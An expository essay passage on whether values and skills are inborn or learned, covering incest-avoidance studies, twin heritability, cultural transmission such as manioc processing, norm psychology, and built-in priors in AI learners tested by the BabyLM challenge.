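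The evidence for the maternal cue is less secure, because the researchers did not record what anyone saw as a child. They inferred the cue when two siblings had the same mother and had lived together since the younger one's birth. About 84% of older siblings met this condition, which leaves few cases for comparison. The researchers accept that their findings are correlational, and that an unidentified cue closely correlated with these two cues could explain them.

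Later surveys have had mixed results. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, studied 322 Chinese students who each had one sibling, of the opposite sex. Among men with an older sister, who lacked the maternal cue, those within three years of her age scored 9.85 on an aversion scale from 2 to 14, compared with 7.15 for those further apart. The age gap made no significant difference for women or for men with a younger sister. Luo had predicted this pattern and takes it as a sign that the first three years count most. Lieberman and colleagues, however, found that the total number of years was the better predictor. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a small study, found an effect of years together for same-sex siblings but not for opposite-sex ones, the reverse of what the model implies.

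Siblings in ordinary families grow up together and are also told that incest is wrong. To separate these two influences, researchers have looked for places where unrelated children grew up like siblings. In Israeli kibbutzim, until about the 1980s, children lived from birth in a communal house with others of their age and saw their parents for a few hours a day. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised this way. Only 14 were between members of the same peer group, and none of those couples had been together for the whole of their first six years.

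These figures count marriages, which are a poor measure of attraction. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) points out that most of these young people left for the army and met partners there. It also cites several earlier observers who reported that the kibbutzim discouraged romance within the group, although Shepher had called the avoidance voluntary. Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim. More than half remembered being attracted to at least one peer, and only two reported aversion. But the interviewers found their subjects partly through personal acquaintance, relied on old memories, and didn't ask how attractive outsiders had seemed by comparison. So growing up together might still have reduced attraction without removing it.

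A 2012 survey by Lieberman and Thalma Lobel of 49 people raised in kibbutzim partly filled that gap. Shor (2015) reports in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* that men felt less attraction to peers they had lived with for longer, but women felt more. Subjects also ranked sex between siblings as far more wrong than sex between classmates, although kibbutz children had spent more time with classmates than with siblings. Shor attributes this to the ordinary incest taboo. Time spent together evidently does not fully explain the moral judgement, at least.

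Taiwan provides a better test because families there wanted the marriages. Some adopted a young girl, raised her with their son and later married the two. In a sample of more than 14,000, Arthur Wolf compared these "minor" marriages with ordinary arranged ones, in which the couple first met at the wedding. The ordinary marriages produced 25% more children, and the minor ones ended in divorce two and a half times as often. Couples in minor marriages had fewer children the younger the girl was when adopted, and the effect was largest for girls adopted before the age of three.

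Critics reply that the adopted girls were often treated harshly, that people ridiculed minor marriages, and that the couples may have grown up thinking of each other as brother and sister. Ridicule can't easily explain why the age at adoption mattered, since all minor marriages would have faced it. Harsh treatment might explain this, because girls adopted earlier endured more of it. The couples had more than four children on average, so whatever they felt was far from an absolute barrier to sex.

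The evidence makes it fairly likely that growing up with someone reduces sexual interest in them, but "aversion" is too strong for what the Taiwanese and kibbutz studies measured. Genes that can't locate learned ideas in the brain could still build in this effect, since it needs only a crude measure of who was around in childhood and no concept of a sibling. The maternal cue would be harder to build in, because a child has to recognise its mother and see that she is caring for a baby.

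### What twins can show

Researchers use infant and sibling studies to look for values that everyone shares, whereas twin studies measure differences between people. Using twin studies to answer questions about what people have in common causes a good deal of confusion.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that twins of both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings. Any extra resemblance between identical twins should then come from the other half of their genes, and doubling it gives an estimate for all of them:

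heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If scores on a questionnaire about respect for authority have a correlation of 0.60 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal twins, heritability is twice the difference, 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50. Shared upbringing accounts for the rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. The remaining 0.40 of the variation in scores comes from everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

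Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so a figure of one half does not mean that genes fix half of any one person's respect for authority. Genes build human feet, yet the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people with fewer lost one through accident or illness. Similarly, if every child were born with an equally strong wish for acceptance, that wish would have a heritability of zero.

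Geoffrey Miller used twin studies as his main evidence against shard theory. In 2022 he cited a meta-analysis of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and the family home typically had little effect. The traits included physical ones, but Miller also listed many studies that found moderate heritability for political, religious, moral and other values. He also argued that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

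Steven Byrnes, who finds twin studies convincing and often cites them, thought the rise was to be expected. If people differ genetically in what they find rewarding, they will gradually find the friends, ideas and habits that suit them. A child whose temperament inclines them to authoritarian politics can't adopt those politics before hearing of them.

A simple learner shows how this works. Let each child's liking for company start at a level set by chance, V₀, and move a tenth of the way towards R, the strength of their inborn reward for company, at every social occasion. After n occasions the liking is:

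V = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) × R + 0.9ⁿ × V₀

Suppose that R differs between children only because of their genes, that V₀ differs only by chance, and that the two are independent and have equal variance. The heritability of the liking is then (1 − 0.9ⁿ)² / [(1 − 0.9ⁿ)² + (0.9ⁿ)²]. Heritability is zero at the start, 32% after five occasions, 78% after ten and 98% after 20. This learner has one built-in social reward and no other social machinery, yet its values become more heritable with age. In real life, new chance events keep affecting the liking, so heritability would level off well below 98%.

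Differences in learning rate could have a similar effect. Alex Turner compared values to mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors were not selected for doing algebra. Genes might make some people learn faster in the brain areas that happen to handle mathematics, without specifying any mathematics. Genes can also influence behavior through other parts of the body. For example, playing basketball is probably heritable largely because height is.

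Quintin Pope, Turner's co-author, was surprised that Miller interpreted shard theory as a blank-slate view. Pope roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Pope said the theory concerns how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how strongly they do so, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

On this point the replies succeed. Nobody in the dispute denied that genes affect what people value, and a heritability of 0.49 can't distinguish a hundred specialised drives from three general ones that vary in strength. Miller's evidence on age is also less uniform than his argument requires, since one of the meta-analyses he cited found that the heritability of personality falls slightly over life. But shard theory gains no support from twin studies either, because it is compatible with almost any heritability,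 and its proponents have yet to say which rewards or learning rates would make people differ in their politics.

The twin figures are now disputed because studies that read DNA directly produce much lower ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* collects arguments from several sides. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer took 17 behavioural traits from a recent genetic study and found a median heritability of 0.048 when he counted only the direct effects of a person's own genes. The figure for cognitive ability was 0.23. The gap also appears outside values, as with schizophrenia, which is about 80% heritable according to twin studies and about 25% according to one common method based on measured DNA. The best genetic predictors capture about 10%.

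Some of the difference may come from rare or complicated genetic effects that DNA studies miss. The geneticist Sasha Gusev thinks twin studies also overestimate heritability. His example is an allergy that develops only in children who have a certain gene and aren't exposed to nuts early at home. Identical twins always match on both, while fraternal twins match on the home but only partly on the gene, so in Gusev's simplified case the correlations are 1 and 0.5. The formula gives 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, or complete heritability, even though a change of diet would have prevented the allergy.

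Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects that adoption studies give results similar to twin studies, although adopted children don't grow up in their biological parents' homes. He adds that if the home mattered in this way, heritability should not keep rising after people leave it. Gusev cites a study that combined three groups of twins, in which the heritability of intelligence was 0.24 in Denmark, 0.36 in the United States and 0.98 in Sweden. Estimates that far apart make it unwise to treat 0.49 as a constant of human nature. But a much lower figure wouldn't show that shard theory is right, because inborn drives that work the same way in everyone wouldn't contribute to heritability.

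## Culture as a second inheritance

Twin studies usually compare people who grew up in the same country, so they can't show how much of what those people want comes from their shared culture. The schoolgirl's worry about her lunchbox would make little sense to a child whose family hunts for its food, whatever their genes. Cultural inheritance passes on skills, norms and values through social learning instead of genes. Other animals have some of it too. Young songbirds learn their tunes from older ones, and Carruthers credits chimpanzees with a few dozen traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones. Human culture differs mainly in how much it accumulates. Each generation starts from what the last one knew, so a group can end up with methods that none of its members could have worked out alone.

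### A poison that takes years

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil, but its bitter varieties release cyanide when eaten. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints passages in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses manioc to show how culture can be "smarter than we are". The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but let the starch and fibre sit for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

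Boiling alone makes bitter manioc less bitter and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea, but according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, it usually leaves at least half of the cyanide in the root. A family that only boiled its manioc might feel well for years before developing goitres, nerve damage or paralysis in the legs.

Learning from reward fails badly here. Garcia's rats could connect a taste with sickness that came hours later, which would be enough to avoid acute poisoning. Suppose a mother drops the two-day wait and the harm comes ten years later. The shortcut saves her time today, so its value goes up. In the temporal-difference formula, even a discount factor of 0.999 per day would shrink a harm ten years away to about 2.6% of its size. Giving more weight to the future wouldn't solve the problem, because by the time she fell ill she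 would have eaten thousands of similar meals, with nothing to mark one of them as the cause. She could also repeat the experiment only a few times in her life.

A new highway in the Bandundu region of Zaire led to an unplanned test of how long cassava needs soaking. Women there used to soak the roots for four or five nights. After the highway opened in 1975, traders asked for firmer roots that would survive the journey, and women who needed cash began soaking them for only one or two nights. The region then had outbreaks of konzo, a disease that permanently paralyses both legs. Banea, Poulter and Rosling, in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, found no such shortcuts in a neighbouring region without konzo, where women treated four nights as the minimum.

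The team also had two local women make flour by three of the shortcut methods. Flour from pounded roots that had soaked for one night contained 26 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, compared with 185 milligrams after two nights. The safe limit is about 10. The extra night made the roots softer, so the pieces dried quickly in the sun, and drying stopped the chemical reaction that breaks the poison down. Someone reasoning sensibly from "soaking removes poison" would have expected the second night to make the flour safer. Banea and colleagues gave the advice "Stick to grandmother's methods" for regions like Bandundu.

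But these women knew that short soaking could make people ill within hours, and they took the risk because they were poor. The neighbouring region also had a practical reason to keep to tradition, since its staple food can't be made from hard roots.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, raise a similar doubt about the Tukanoans. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the research that Henrich relies on, whether the final wait changes the bread. Dufour replied that it gives the bread a more sourdough-like taste and a better texture, both of which people prefer, and that it takes time but little effort. So a Tukanoan woman may wait two days for the same reason that a baker lets dough rise. Henrich's supporters can point out that dangerous amounts of cyanide are too small to taste, as *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*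 notes. People therefore can't use bitterness to guide the last step, but they could still use sourness. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may have copied the wait first and come to like the result later. They suggest offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures, which would be a good test.

The objection weakens the case for blind faith in tradition but not the case for accumulation, which doesn't require anyone to understand the chemistry. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, illustrate how a method could build up one step at a time. In their example, peeling removes 50% of the cyanide present, cooking removes 45% and soaking removes 31%. Grating removes none by itself but increases the amount soaking removes to 41%. Peeling, soaking and cooking together leave 19% of the cyanide (0.5 × 0.69 × 0.55), and adding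 grating lowers this to 16%. If people keep a new step only when it helps immediately, they will adopt grating only after they already soak their roots. That rules out half of the 24 possible orders, but a group can still reach the best method by the other 12. The percentages are only illustrative, and the model assumes that something favours each improvement, which is a hard condition to meet when the harm is slow.

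The Polar Inuit of Greenland provide better evidence that individuals can't easily replace lost knowledge. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the group's older, more knowledgeable members. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but didn't know how to make them. They went without for about 40 years, although their population was shrinking and the local streams had plenty of fish. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the missing tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

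Small groups may lose skills even without an epidemic, because most pupils do slightly worse than their teachers. If only one pupil in 500 makes a better tool than the teacher's, a group with 50 pupils has about a 10% chance of producing one in a generation, while a group with 1,000 has an 86% chance. Henrich used this kind of model to explain why Tasmanians lost bone tools, fish traps and cold-weather clothing after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

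### When copying beats learning alone

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying doesn't necessarily help a population, even though it spares people the effort of finding things out. *Model 18*, an online tutorial, rebuilds his argument with numbers. Everyone has a basic fitness of 1 and gains another 1 for behaving correctly. Learning alone reduces fitness by 0.2 and succeeds half the time, so it gives an average fitness of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Copying doesn't reduce fitness, but each copier imitates a random member of the previous generation. In one generation out of ten, the environment changes and all the old behaviour becomes wrong.

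If q is the share of people who behave correctly, a copier's average fitness is 1 + 0.9q. The value of q depends on s, the share of people who copy:

q = 0.5(1 − s) / (1 − 0.9s)

| Share who copy | Share who behave correctly | Fitness of copiers | Fitness of lone learners | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.41 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 83% | 33% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
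| 95% | 17% | 1.16 | 1.3 | 1.16 |

The first copiers do very well, because nearly everyone they imitate has checked the environment recently. Selection favours copying, so copiers become more common. But they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date. Copying stops spreading at 83%, where average fitness is 1.3, the same as before anyone copied. This result is called Rogers's paradox. Boyd and colleagues compare copying to cheating on a test, which saves the cheat work but adds nothing to what the class knows. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* extends the simulations to people and AI systems that learn from each other.

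The paradox depends on the assumption that each person either always copies or never does. A "critical" learner copies first, and tries learning alone only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. In the simulation, critical learners nearly take over. With the same numbers, a population of only critical learners would behave correctly 91% of the time and have an average fitness of about 1.87. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* reports that the result also depends on where individuals live relative to one another, and that even pure copying sometimes raises average fitness as a result.

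Critical learning probably explains much of the benefit of culture in everyday matters, where people soon find out whether a bow shoots or a trap catches anything. It can't explain how people came to process manioc safely, because it requires the learner to notice that the copied behaviour is wrong, and boiled manioc can taste fine while still being poisonous.

### Whom to copy

People who can't judge a method themselves can still do better than copying at random, for example by copying whoever is successful. Boyd and colleagues imagine an Inuit hunter who sees that his uncle's bow shoots further than his own. He copies its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, although only the plaiting matters. Copying the other details does little harm, and the better plaiting spreads without anyone knowing that it is what improves the bow.

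When learners can't easily see who is successful, they use prestige as a substitute and copy the people others admire. Many fish that Fijians eat contain toxins that are especially dangerous in pregnancy, and local taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat these fish. The women agree on the taboos but give quite different reasons for them. They seem to have learned the rules largely from prestigious women, and the explanations hardly spread.

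Copying the majority also works because it combines many people's judgments, and it works best when those people chose independently. If 11 neighbours each choose independently between two planting methods, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better one, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them instead copy the eleventh, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

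Age can also be a guide to whom to copy. Suppose half of a group's young adults prepare manioc safely, and that 99% of them survive each year, compared with 97% of the others. After 40 years, about 69% of the survivors will be people who prepare it safely, even if nobody has learned from the deaths. Deffner and McElreath (2020), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, found that dividing a population into age groups does not by itself resolve Rogers's paradox. But copying became much more useful when correct behaviour helped people survive. On average, 98% of the simulated population then copied, compared with 38% when correct behaviour affected only fertility. This process is slow and needs a stable environment, but unlike trial and error, it can work when a harm takes decades to appear.

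All these biases can also spread useless or harmful practices. People buy underwear because a famous basketball player advertises it, and some people who admire climbers risk their lives on icy peaks. A schoolgirl who copies the most popular girl in her class may pick up her confidence, but also her handwriting and her dislike of lunchboxes.

### Evolved adaptations or cognitive gadgets

Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson think natural selection built these biases into people because culture had become essential to survival. Carruthers agrees, and adds a readiness to learn from adults who make eye contact or use the child's name, and emotions that make people care about local norms. People imitate those with prestige indiscriminately, which he takes as a sign that the bias is innate rather than strategic. That isn't a strong argument, because people often apply learned habits too broadly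 as well. A child who gets good results from copying capable people might easily go on to copy their clothes.

Heyes thinks genes supply much less. In her account, they make small changes that keep a child close to other people and attentive to them, while general learning builds the gadgets, such as imitation and mind reading. Human skulls have become less masculine over the last 200,000 years, which suggests that selection made people less aggressive. Newborns turn further to follow a face-like triangle of dark blobs than the same triangle upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear similar artificial sounds. Babies also seem to enjoy events triggered by their own actions, and those events usually involve people.

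Reading shows that this can happen. The patch of visual cortex that literate adults use for reading lies in much the same place in the left hemisphere from person to person, even across quite different scripts. Reading is also fast and hard to switch off. Writing is far too recent for a reading module to have evolved, though these features might suggest one. The regular location probably has the same sort of explanation as the face patches in Arcaro and Livingstone's work. Readers look straight at small, detailed shapes, so the input falls on the same part of an inherited map, and the region also needs good connections to the areas that handle language.

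A nativist can accept all this. Carruthers bases his case on traits that are universal, appear early and would have helped our ancestors, and reading is none of these. Children need years of deliberate teaching to read, whereas they learn to talk and to guess what others want without lessons. Heyes can reply that everyday conversation contains a lot of informal teaching. So the example of reading removes one kind of evidence for innateness, but it doesn't show that mind reading develops as reading does.

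Experiments on mind reading have given mixed results. In one that Carruthers describes, apes watched a man with a stick chase someone in a gorilla suit, who then moved to a new hiding place without the man seeing. Most of the apes looked first at the place where the man wrongly believed the "gorilla" was. If that result holds up, at least part of mind reading does not depend on human culture. But Carruthers notes that a large group of laboratories reportedly failed to repeat a key study in which infants seemed to expect a person to act on a false belief.

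Heyes proposes a general way to settle such disputes, which is to ask whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to learn the skill from. If they don't, genes must supply the rest, but if they do, the skill should vary with how much of that information each child gets. Critics accuse Heyes of choosing evidence selectively, including evidence on how heritable imitation and mind reading are. As with values, though, heritability can't show whether these skills are built in or learned.

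### Children who copy too much

In the usual test of faithful copying, an adult opens a puzzle box to get a reward and includes some pointless steps, such as tapping the lid. Children tend to copy all the steps, even when they can see that some do nothing, a behaviour psychologists call over-imitation. Chimpanzees mostly skip the useless steps.

Henrich reports that people copy the pointless steps even when they are alone, when they think the experiment is over, and after the experimenter has told them not to. They copy more when the adult they are watching is older or has higher status. People in the Kalahari Desert, whose communities lived by foraging until recent decades, copy at least as faithfully as Western students.

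Copying steps that look useless, known as over-imitation, makes sense in a world full of practices like manioc processing, where such a step may be important. It fits Henrich's theory well, but this doesn't show that the tendency is innate. Over-imitation increases with age when the task is puzzling enough, as we would expect if children gradually learn that adults usually have reasons for what they do, or that adults are pleased when children copy them properly. In work that Carruthers cites, children copied the useless steps after an adult had made eye contact or used their name, but otherwise copied only what mattered. He takes this as evidence for an inborn response to teaching, but most children could equally have learned this response by the time researchers test them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to study children whose parents rarely teach or reward copying,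 or measure how much over-imitation changes with training.

### Where norms come from

Researchers now have the same dispute about norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norm psychology as the mechanisms by which people learn, comply with and enforce norms. In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argued that people inherit machinery for doing this. In their model, one part identifies the local rules, and another stores them and produces a desire to obey them and to punish anyone who doesn't.

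Their supporters point out that every known society has norms, and that children enforce them early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does a task differently from the way an adult did it, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish someone who divides things unfairly between others. Adults also give money to anonymous strangers in games they play only once, which is hard to explain as a plan for later gain.

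In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2024) argues instead that much of the same behaviour comes from general processes that other animals share, including learning from reward. A child whose parents have praised sharing thousands of times may go on sharing when nobody is watching, because the act itself has acquired value. On this account, the more explicit part, such as saying that somebody broke a rule, is a "gadget" that children build from mind reading and reasoning as they talk with other people. Heyes says the aim is to set up fair tests, not to prove the gadget account right. Westra and Andrews (2023) are broadly sympathetic, but suspect that an even wider range of processes is involved.

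The ultimatum game shows how much norms vary. One player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any offer, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer almost nothing. In a study published in 2001, Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, usually for a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries typically offer between 40% and 50%.

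Offers were higher in societies that traded more in markets and in those where people made their living by cooperating beyond the family. Within each society, age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation in offers. A 2010 follow-up measured market involvement by the share of its food a household bought, and again found larger offers where that share was higher. People may learn to deal fairly with strangers by trading in markets, but fair-minded groups may also find it easier to trade, and 15 societies are too few to rule out other causes. People probably also apply rules from everyday life to the game. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

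These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed, inborn sense of what counts as a fair share. They don't show whether people learn their local standard through a specialized mechanism or through general learning, since both accounts predict that standards will differ. They suggest that a researcher who tested only students would easily mistake a local norm for human nature.

### How a borrowed value becomes a real one

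People can learn from others what to want, as well as what to do. Chili peppers activate pain receptors, and babies and other primates dislike them. Yet about a quarter of the world's adults eat them regularly, and many love them. Research in highland Mexico found that children acquire the taste gradually, without pressure, by eating with people who enjoy the peppers. The burning doesn't fade, so psychologists think the children come to interpret it as exciting. According to Boyd and colleagues, attempts to give rats the same taste through reinforcement have failed.

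Carruthers thinks this works in people because expectations about how good something is can directly change how good it feels, much as a placebo reduces pain. People enjoy a wine more if they believe it was expensive. In one experiment, children formed a preference between two imaginary groups after an adult told them that one was good and the other bad, but not after seeing the groups paired with pleasant or unpleasant things. If a child believes the adults around her when they call a food delicious or an act shameful, this mechanism would give her a matching feeling, which approval and disapproval could then strengthen.

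If he is right, genes could help transmit thousands of values without specifying any of them. The idea doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because the mechanism would be inborn but would apply equally to food, music and morals. Carruthers himself isn't sure whether to call it nativist. The idea is also less certain than the individual placebo findings. A behaviourist could say that words like "good" have predicted rewards throughout a child's life, which would make them more effective than a few pictures in a laboratory. Researchers have also done little to test whether other animals' expectations affect their feelings in the same way, so it is too early to say that the mechanism evolved for culture.

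## Built-in priors and general learning in AI

The designers of an AI system can build something in at five places.

| Place | Example | What the learner then favours |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A convolutional network looks through small windows and applies the same detectors in each | Patterns of neighbouring pixels, wherever they appear |
| Starting weights | An image classifier starts from weights that another network learned from photographs | Edges, textures and other features common to most pictures |
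| Training objective | A language model fills in missing words, with extra practice on the ones it predicts badly | Regularities it has not yet picked up |
| Reward | A game-playing agent gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations | Exploration |
| Data and curriculum | A language model gets short sentences before long ones | Simple patterns first |

Some researchers want to copy these choices from the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists proposals to fine-tune AI systems on brain data, infer the brain's loss functions, and train systems on a curriculum that retraces evolution, though it calls many of them embryonic.

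### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

AI designers have to choose which assumptions to build into a learner, because no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose. Zador cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that every learner does badly on some distribution of data.

Suppose an island has red, blue and green berries, and each kind is either safe or poisonous. That makes 2³ = 8 possible islands, and suppose they are all equally likely. A forager tries the red and blue berries and finds both safe. Two islands fit this evidence, one where green berries are safe and one where they are poisonous. A forager who expects green to be like the others is right on the first island, and one who expects the opposite is right on the second. The same thing happens whatever the first two berries turn out to be. So for any rule A that predicts the third berry from the first two:

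(1/8) Σ accuracy(A, f) = 1/2

where the sum runs over all eight islands f. No rule beats a coin toss on average.

Now suppose berries on an island usually match. The two islands where all three kinds agree have a probability of 0.4 each, and the other six share the remaining 0.2. After two safe berries, the chance that green is safe is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.033), or about 92%. The forager who expects berries to match now does well because that bias happens to suit the islands.

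The theorem therefore proves that a learner needs some bias, but not that the bias has to be human-like or concern a particular subject. Its average gives equal weight to every possible world, and nearly all of them are noise. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million kinds of berry, which can be divided into safe and poisonous in 2^1,048,576 ways. Computer programs shorter than 1,000 bits could produce fewer than 2^1,000 of those divisions. If the real world is one of the comparatively few that follow short rules, a broad preference for simplicity may be enough.

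In Zador's own example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2n + (4/3)(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also fits all four numbers and gives 42 next. A learner that prefers straight lines to more complicated curves will answer 10 without any subject-specific knowledge. Experiments are needed to determine how much a learner needs beyond this preference.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

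In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that AI systems should start with something like an infant's grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals. One of their examples was a network that had learned Atari games from about 924 hours of play per game, whereas the people it was compared with had practised for two hours. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that AlphaZero's programmers had given it the rules and a tree search, a procedure for looking ahead through possible moves, even though it had a reputation for starting from nothing. Zador wrote in 2019 that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, that nobody could build a machine to load a dishwasher, and that scaling up current methods seemed unlikely to change this.

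Sutton drew the opposite conclusion from history in *The Bitter Lesson*, also in 2019. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had built human knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods with more computing power later did better. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, in a passage quoted in geohot's *where the bitter lesson ends* (2024).

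Tree search is one of those two methods, so Marcus's best example supports Sutton almost as well as it supports Marcus. AlphaZero didn't start blank, but apart from the rules, most of what its programmers built in was general. DeepMind's later program MuZero kept only the search and learned to predict the effects of moves itself.

The programmer George Hotz, who writes as Geohot, asks how far to apply the lesson. He thinks a self-driving program shouldn't have built-in knowledge of traffic cones, since human DNA doesn't contain any. But evolution is also a kind of search, and Hotz asks why a designer should hard-code even the things that are in DNA. The practical reason is that nobody has the computing power to rerun evolution.

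The pessimistic forecasts about general learners have mostly failed. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero, which had no built-in knowledge of objects or people, exceeded the typical human score across a set of Atari games after two hours of play on each, though not on every game. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (2020) described another supposed limit, that neural language models could not recombine words as systematically as people, who immediately understand "dax twice" once they learn a new verb, "dax". In 2023 Lake himself, with Marco Baroni, reported that a standard network did this about as well as people after the network had practised on many small invented languages. By 2025, as Patel pointed out to Sutton in the interview *Richard Sutton*, language models had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical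 Olympiad. The same year, the company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, using a general network design that the company had also trained to fold towels. Zador's specific example therefore no longer holds, though a demonstration in a kitchen doesn't show that robots can cope with the outdoors as a mouse can.

The critics had a stronger case about data, and simple arithmetic shows why both sides could point to successes. Suppose each observation doubles the odds in favour of the right rule. A learner that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against that rule needs about ten more observations than one that starts at even odds. Ten extra observations matter a great deal if each one means eating a berry that may be poisonous, but very little among a billion web pages. Pandey and colleagues' comparison fits this pattern, with convolutional networks beating transformers when only 80,000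 images were used.

Models are also still unreliable in 2026. A model can fail an easy question after answering a much harder one, and its weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so it doesn't learn from the mistake. In an October 2025 interview, Patel named continual learning as one of the obvious things missing. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

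### Language and the poverty of the stimulus

Language is the best test of how much a learner needs to start with, because researchers know roughly how much of it children hear and can give a machine the same amount. Chomsky's argument for innate grammar, known as the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, has three steps:

1. The sentences a child hears fit an unlimited number of grammars.
2. Children nevertheless settle on grammars with the same complex rules.
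3. Nothing in general learning would make them all choose alike, so they must start with constraints that are specific to language.

The usual example is turning a statement into a question. "The girl is smiling" becomes "Is the girl smiling?" The correct rule is to move the "is" of the main clause to the front, so it depends on how phrases nest inside each other and not on word order alone. A child could instead conclude that the first "is" moves, which works here but would turn "The girl who is tall is smiling" into "Is the girl who tall is smiling?" Children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet they learn the correct one.

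The third step is the only one that an experiment with a machine could refute. If a network with no built-in grammar learned these rules from as much language as a child is exposed to, general learning would be enough to acquire them. Failure would show much less, because another general learner might succeed.

Since 2023, the yearly BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train language models on small amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth round, which limits one track to 10 million words and another to 100 million, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. For comparison, children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13.

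The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

| Who took the test | Words in the training text | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50% |
| Best of ten leading entries, September 2026 | 10 million | 73% |
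| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| Best English entry, May 2026 | 100 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | | About 90% |
| Majority vote of people | | 96% |

The September figure comes from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, whose own model had the highest average score across nine measures in the smaller track. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the May figure and reports best scores of 82% in Dutch and 79% in Chinese, from 50 million words each.

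The newer models haven't necessarily got worse at grammar. Teams in 2024 could train on the same text as many times as they liked. As Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, more passes had improved performance, so the organisers capped the total training text, counting repeats, at ten times the corpus limit. The ten leading entries in September were also those with the highest overall averages, so they may not have been the best at BLiMP.

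Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) conclude in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that these results do not refute Chomsky's argument. BLiMP covers common constructions, and scores fall on the rarer ones that the argument is about. A standard model trained on 10 million words got 65% on a test of these rarer constructions and was barely above chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words, about what a child hears by the age of five, didn't help with questions. In a separate study, networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children also failed to follow the nested rule. Bazin and colleagues add that none of this proves that an innate grammar is necessary.

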